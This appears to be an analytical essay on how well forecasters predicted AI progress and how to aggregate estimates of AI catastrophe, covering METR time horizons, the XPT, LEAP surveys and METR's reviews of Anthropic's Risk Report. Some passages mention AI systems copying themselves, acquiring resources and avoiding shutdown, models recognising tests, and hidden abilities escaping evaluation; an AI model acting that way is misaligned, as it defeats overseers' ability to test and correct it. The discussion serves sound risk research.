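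If the question is resolved using METR's published figures, the panel's forecast could look accurate only because METR ran out of hard enough tasks. The same can happen with forecasts about any benchmark where AI systems can do nearly all the tasks.

The published figures are also less exact than they look when given to a tenth of an hour. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for humans' failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The same correction would raise the Mythos preview's horizon from 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, well above the panel's medians. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the answer to a question about growth would have depended less on the method than the answer to one about hours.

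Even the growth rate of AI time horizons needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

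Naam's main objection is that even a correct horizon overstates what AI systems can do at work, because benchmark tasks are tidy and have clear answers, unlike real research. Naam calculates that the reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI's internal data imply for its own research tasks. Forecasters who expected slow progress may have been wrong about benchmarks but closer to the truth about office work. However, revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected, which is evidence against this because customers pay for useful work.

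### A crowd that came close

A survey on AI progress in 2025 is the best evidence that a simple median can work. The organisation AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast how AI would develop over the year. The combined forecast was the median of everyone's median predictions, as explained in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results:

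| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on a third, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. This is a much better record than the XPT's.

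The forecasters had some advantages. They were looking only one year ahead, compared with up to three for the XPT's participants. About two thirds of the forecasters also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They were also an unusual group, half of whom expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They may have been accurate because they understood AI, or because they always expect fast progress and that year's progress happened to be fast.

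The details don't support the second explanation very well. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them earlier, and if anything slightly more accurately. The benchmark results therefore can't show whose date is right. This also weakens an inference by the AI Futures Project, which noted that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030.

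The crowd did worse on events outside the benchmarks. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. The crowd also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

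On three further questions, forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in a given area. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the crowd's Brier score was 0.26, about the same as if it had forecast 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much about the crowd's skill, but these were the questions most directly related to catastrophic risk.

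### People who expected faster progress

Some forecasters were too optimistic about AI progress. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too early, and suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known public predictions by September 2026. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its sample probably makes AI leaders look worse than they are. The speakers also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it impossible to check their calibration.

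*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a better test because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The result depends partly on the averaging method, since averaging over categories of predictions gives 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

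The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so it isn't surprising that progress has been slower than in the scenario. The scenario still underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

Expecting fast progress was also a mistake for a time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 at once fairly convincing arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by that summer. METR measured GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a crowd that had corrected its earlier pessimism by moving to the fast scenario would have been wrong again.

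### The revisions of November 2026

Many forecasters have since moved their dates for more advanced AI earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave earlier estimates for an AI system that could replace a company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

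The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the one who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

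Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

One of their methods for making the new forecast kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. But a model that gives less than a 4% chance to what then happens may be wrong, and the few simulations that match are the part of it that past data have tested least. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's estimate is also uncertain. The group said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up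 of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up of 1.3 would leave much less to explain.

In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on the wider change among experts. If Sentinel and these experts were reacting to the same evidence of faster research, their agreement counts for little more than a single revision would.

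Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that this consistency strengthens the evidence. Between two surveys of AI researchers in the same series, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But these methods are less independent than they look, because researchers, traders and modellers all follow the same news about the same AI systems.

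These revisions don't show which forecasts are accurate. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050 if it comes before 2100, and the median superforecaster predicted 2047. Those dates could be twenty years too late, or the error could be in the November forecasts, which may be twenty years too early.

### Causes of the misses and their remedies

The clearest example of what went wrong is the LEAP panel's median forecast of time horizons, which almost exactly matched the historical trend instead of the faster trend of 2025. Going from 1.5 hours on April 20 to the median of 3.4 hours at the end of the year takes 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. The 2025 trend would have given 5.6 hours.

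The experts' forecasts for later years did not follow any past trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Even if AI systems reached that horizon on 1 January 2030, horizons would have to double only once every 2.4 years after 2026. A slowdown this sharp needed strong evidence, though some slowdown was reasonable to expect, since Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that growth in computing power and staff would slow.

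The remedy for neglected trends is to show forecasters the trend before they answer, or to include it in the average as if it were another forecaster. Epoch AI thinks this would have helped with Cybench, where many people wrote that the benchmark was hard without working out what past progress implied. It is less mechanical than it sounds, because someone has to choose the trend. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster extended FrontierMath's progress over the past year by another nine months:

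| Score taken as the starting point at the end of 2024 | Same gain in percentage points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 69% | 90% |
| 24%, after o3 | 52% | 54% |

The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. Only one of the four extrapolations came close, and there was no obvious reason to choose it at the time. Todd admits to making both possible mistakes. Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it was a doubling.

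Ranges that are too narrow need a different remedy. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon (the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time) at the end of the year, when the record was about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra expected more than 100 by December.

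A doubling time of 210 days would have given about 16 hours by the end of the year, and one of 120 days about 38. Cotra's range covered both trends but left only a 20% chance for anything faster. Reaching 100 hours would take a doubling every 81 days. Calibration training might help here, since it widened the Canadian analysts' ranges. Averaging people's whole distributions might also help, because taking the median of their medians discards all information about how unsure they were, but neither method would have done much to correct the median.

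Two of Todd's five formal forecasts had results outside the stated ranges, but this is weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow. If they were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

Recalibration is the natural remedy for an error that all forecasters share, but the XPT provides too little data for it. All four AI events happened, so a formula fitted to them alone would raise every forecast to 100%, and any milder correction would be a guess. Raising all forecasts of technological progress would have made the climate forecasts worse, and raising only the AI forecasts would have worsened some of the good ones for 2025. Raising the LEAP panel's forecasts would have improved them, but nobody could have known that from the record in early 2025.

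Some of the misses may also not be independent. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes problem all test mathematical reasoning, so a single advance could have caused several of them. It probably didn't cause them all, because forecasts were too low in 2022, again by 2025 and again in 2026, and the later forecasters could have known about the earlier misses.

Organisers can separate these explanations by asking forecasters about the common cause directly. For example, a forecaster might give fast overall progress a 20% chance, and a particular mathematical milestone a 60% chance if progress is fast and 5% if it isn't, which makes the milestone 16% likely overall. If progress turns out to be fast, scorers can count one error about its pace and judge the 60% separately, instead of counting every underestimated milestone as a new error.

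A larger crowd of the same kind would have helped very little. The XPT's median had already removed much of the random error, and even combining two quite different groups improved the score on the AI questions by less than 0.01. The 2025 survey suggests that a crowd with different knowledge might have done better, although the survey's shorter time span gave it an advantage over the XPT.

More general calibration training would probably not have fixed the medians either. Superforecasters have excellent records on other subjects, but they gave AI's successes the lowest probabilities. Feedback on AI questions looks more useful. Todd reports making better forecasts after correcting the two mistakes about trends at the end of 2025. LEAP's superforecasters have also changed their views more than its experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39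 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' estimate rose 0.20. The superforecasters now expect the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

But even very good forecasters who get feedback can misjudge AI progress when its pace changes. Cotra came third out of 421 people in the survey for 2025, yet less than two months after making her forecast for 2026, she decided it was much too low.

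## Aggregating estimates of AI catastrophe

People who forecast AI catastrophe by 2100 can't find out within months, as Cotra did, that they were wrong. Anyone who combines their estimates has to decide how much weight to give each one without knowing who is right.

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022. Hadshar gives the medians below. The threshold for a catastrophe is again 10% of humans killed, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

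| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 people produced the experts' figures. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but the ratio rises to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 200 for extinction by 2030. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will arrive.

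The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Those who gave low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high estimates listed possible weapons, such as engineered viruses, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of this discussion did not materially move either side.

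The discussions may have been part of the problem. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another had wanted video calls because written comments seemed a poor way to examine complicated disagreements.

### A longer attempt to agree

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a follow-up to the XPT in April and May 2023 that gave people more time and better ways to talk. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 people worried about AI, whom they expected to put it above 10%. They found the worried group mostly through staff at the funder Open Philanthropy.

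Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side would.

The sceptics and the worried group still disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. A lack of time or understanding therefore explains little of the disagreement.

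The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

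| | Chance of such a finding by 2030 | Estimate for 2100 if it happens | Estimate for 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

Part of the reason is that a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more. A consistent sceptic has to expect most news to leave their estimate about where it is.

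Progress in AI capability was a surprisingly weak crux. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median worried participant at 20% instead of 24%. AI's mathematical successes in 2026 surprised many forecasters, but by these participants' own account, such successes should hardly change their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the worried group was whether respected AI safety researchers would change theirs.

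The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Because 2100 lies between those dates, the two groups' disagreement about timing leads to very different probabilities when they are asked about 2100.

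The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. None of the methods for combining forecasts can determine which of these reference classes to use.

### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a LEAP survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined an AI catastrophe by the same 10% threshold as the XPT, but asked for separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe:

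| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts show how news about AI capability should change estimates of risk. If someone accepts them and considers only these two scenarios, a 25% chance of rapid progress implies a 4% risk by 2100. Raising that chance to 75% doubles the risk to 8%. Underestimating AI progress, as many forecasters did, can therefore lead to underestimating the danger. But even someone who knew how fast AI would progress would still depend on the experts' judgement for the 2% and 10% estimates.

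The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters don't expect AI to be safer than experts do at every scale of harm, and their disagreement with experts in 2022 was about far larger disasters.

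### Who gets counted

On the AI questions, the XPT had about three superforecasters for every AI expert. If each superforecaster had said 0.38% and each expert 3%, the geometric mean of everyone's odds would have given a 0.64% chance of extinction by 2100. With three experts for every superforecaster, it would have given 1.8%. The aggregate can therefore change almost threefold depending on how many of each group the organisers recruit.

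The averaging rule matters even more when views are further apart. The final medians in the 2023 project were 0.12% and 20%. Their mean is about 10%, while their geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so neither average represents the opinion of any wider group.

The XPT's experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

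A dropout rate that high could change a median a lot. If 60 of 100 experts put a risk at 1% and 40 put it at 5%, the median is 1%. If 36 of the first group and 15 of the second then drop out, 24 and 25 remain, and the median rises to 5% without anyone changing their mind. There is no evidence that the XPT's dropouts followed this pattern. One forum reader suspected that experts who are open to unusual ideas are more likely both to join such a tournament and to accept arguments for extinction risk, but nobody had tested this.

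Selection affects superforecasters too. They earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, where dramatic change is uncommon. Selecting forecasters this way may favour people who expect the world to stay roughly as it is. That expectation is right for most questions, but it can badly mislead them about a technology that breaks the pattern.

The gap between the groups also appears in forecasts about nuclear war. Another reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that experts' median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The gap on AI is much wider in percentage points but almost the same in relative terms. Specialists may see dangers that outsiders miss, or people who fear a danger may be more likely to specialise in it. The institute also found that participants who gave higher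 estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how people think about disasters in general.

### How the question is asked

Nobody knows for certain why the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when given as odds than as percentages. In the discussion of the result, one reader suggested that people who see a percentage sign tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99. Another thought that giving examples of very unlikely events would have a stronger effect than using odds.

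Even if the effect is smaller for experts and superforecasters, it could still be large. One reader imagined that switching to odds would lower superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear, and both estimates would be too low to influence most policies.

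Those factors are invented, and the real ones could be close to 1. But if everyone answers in the same format, averaging can't reveal or remove the effect. Organisers could easily measure it by randomly assigning half of a panel to answer in percentages and the other half in odds, with the same examples. If the two halves gave very different answers, the organisers would know not to treat either number as a considered probability.

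### Why nobody can learn the weights

With enough settled questions, an analyst could tell which group deserves more weight, as Cooke does with experts on volcanoes. The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT's 38 settled questions to sort participants into four groups by accuracy, then compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were also almost equally accurate.

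Accuracy and good judgement about catastrophe could still be related. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the XPT could easily have missed a weaker one. The test also compares accuracy only with how high people's estimates of catastrophe are, because nobody knows how correct those estimates are. If the most accurate people had given much lower estimates, that would have been a reason to lower the average. They didn't, so the record gives no reason to move the average either way.

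Other track records are inconclusive. A forum reader noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community had both done very well in a forecasting competition and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that forecasters in the same community influence one another. According to Hadshar, Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, between the XPT's two medians.

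More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will look better on the pace of AI progress, but their view of what AGI would do to humanity will remain untested.

### Choosing between the groups

People who side with the superforecasters can point to their longer record. Superforecasters have beaten other forecasters for years on questions that have been resolved, largely because their judgements contain less noise and bias. They are also less likely than AI experts to work among people who share their fears. But their record covers short-range questions, and some superforecasters admitted that they lacked the expertise to answer technical ones. The group's estimates for 2030 are also extremely small, and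 even well-calibrated volunteers in the IARPA tournaments did badly when they ruled events out.

The experts' forecasts may deserve more weight because the question concerns a new technology, where an average over past events may be little help. People who work with AI systems are more likely to notice when those systems start to behave in a new way. The XPT's experts were also closer to the truth on all four settled AI benchmarks. But someone can know how to build or test an AI system without knowing how governments would respond to a disaster or how hard it would be to kill 800 million people. Many of the experts' advantages therefore apply to only part of the question. The XPT's recruitment may also have favoured people who were already worried.

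If neither superforecasters nor AI experts have earned more trust, averaging the two groups' forecasts equally seems fair. The average forecast also can't score worse than the average of the two groups' scores, whatever happens. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the mean of the groups' estimates, 2.13% and 12%, is about 7%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 5%. The objection is that equal weighting is itself a judgement, because it treats "superforecasters" and "AI experts" as the natural groups when an organiser could equally well have divided people into economists, engineers and historians. A single number also hides the disagreement, which readers may need to know about.

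The remaining option is to report both estimates and look for policies that make sense under either. About 800 million people would die in a catastrophe that just met the XPT's threshold. Suppose a safety measure removes one hundredth of the risk. It would save about 170,000 lives on average under the superforecasters' estimate and about 960,000 under the experts' estimate. If it costs little, both groups should support it. Hadshar reports that both groups chose to give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to spend on existential risks, and the largest share of 100 extra researchers' time. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project regarded even a 1% risk as far too high.

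This approach stops working when a policy has serious downsides. A decades-long ban on advanced AI might delay cures for diseases that kill millions, so it could be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is 12% but not if it is 2%. A government that refuses to choose between the estimates still has to decide whether to impose the ban, and its decision will in practice favour one of them.

To report disagreement more fully, Lohn (2026) proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that each expert divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, instead of giving one probability. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star is one sixth and the evidence against it is two sixths, leaving three sixths for ignorance.

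Two experts can then give very different probabilities although they see equally little evidence for catastrophe. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

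These two people disagree only about the case against catastrophe, so they should spend their time on that. But the numbers are hypothetical, because nobody had asked the participants to divide their views this way.

The proposal also requires choosing a rule for combining experts. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%. If each assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2%, as does extremising with a prior of 50% and an exponent of 2. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that people have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. The best reason to ask for them is that experts then have to show how much of an estimate comes from evidence.

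### Evidence that could change the estimates

Neither training nor averaging adds a fact about AI. Tests of AI systems can, and their effect on an estimate depends on one ratio:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the result if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

Suppose a test produces an alarming result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The XPT experts' 12% should rise to 58% and the superforecasters' 2.13% to 18%. After a reassuring result of the same strength, the estimates should fall to 1.3% and 0.2%. The experts' odds remain about six times the superforecasters' in both cases, so new evidence need not make the groups agree. It can still bring both estimates closer to the truth, whereas averaging the old estimates can't do that if they are both too high or both too low.

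A good test result is more reassuring if the test was likely to catch a problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 12% chance that an AI model is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing a test. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 10%. If a dangerous model would pass just 10% of the time, a pass should lower it to about 1.4%.

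METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show that real evidence is far from the second case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument relied partly on the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely to be widespread. Anthropic said the argument could fail if, for example, models recognised tests more often than it believed or their abilities changed suddenly as they grew larger.

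METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

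A low risk estimate based on models' limited abilities may not last, because each new model is more capable. The verdict also covered only the models Anthropic had in July 2026, whereas the XPT forecasts covered every AI system built before 2100. The verdict is therefore weak evidence for the superforecasters' low estimates.

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

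Greater access to evidence didn't remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it showed overall. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers.

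Outside forecasters can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of what led to them. If 50 forecasters lower their estimates because METR called the risk low, their average will look like agreement among 50 people, although it depends on one organisation's judgement.
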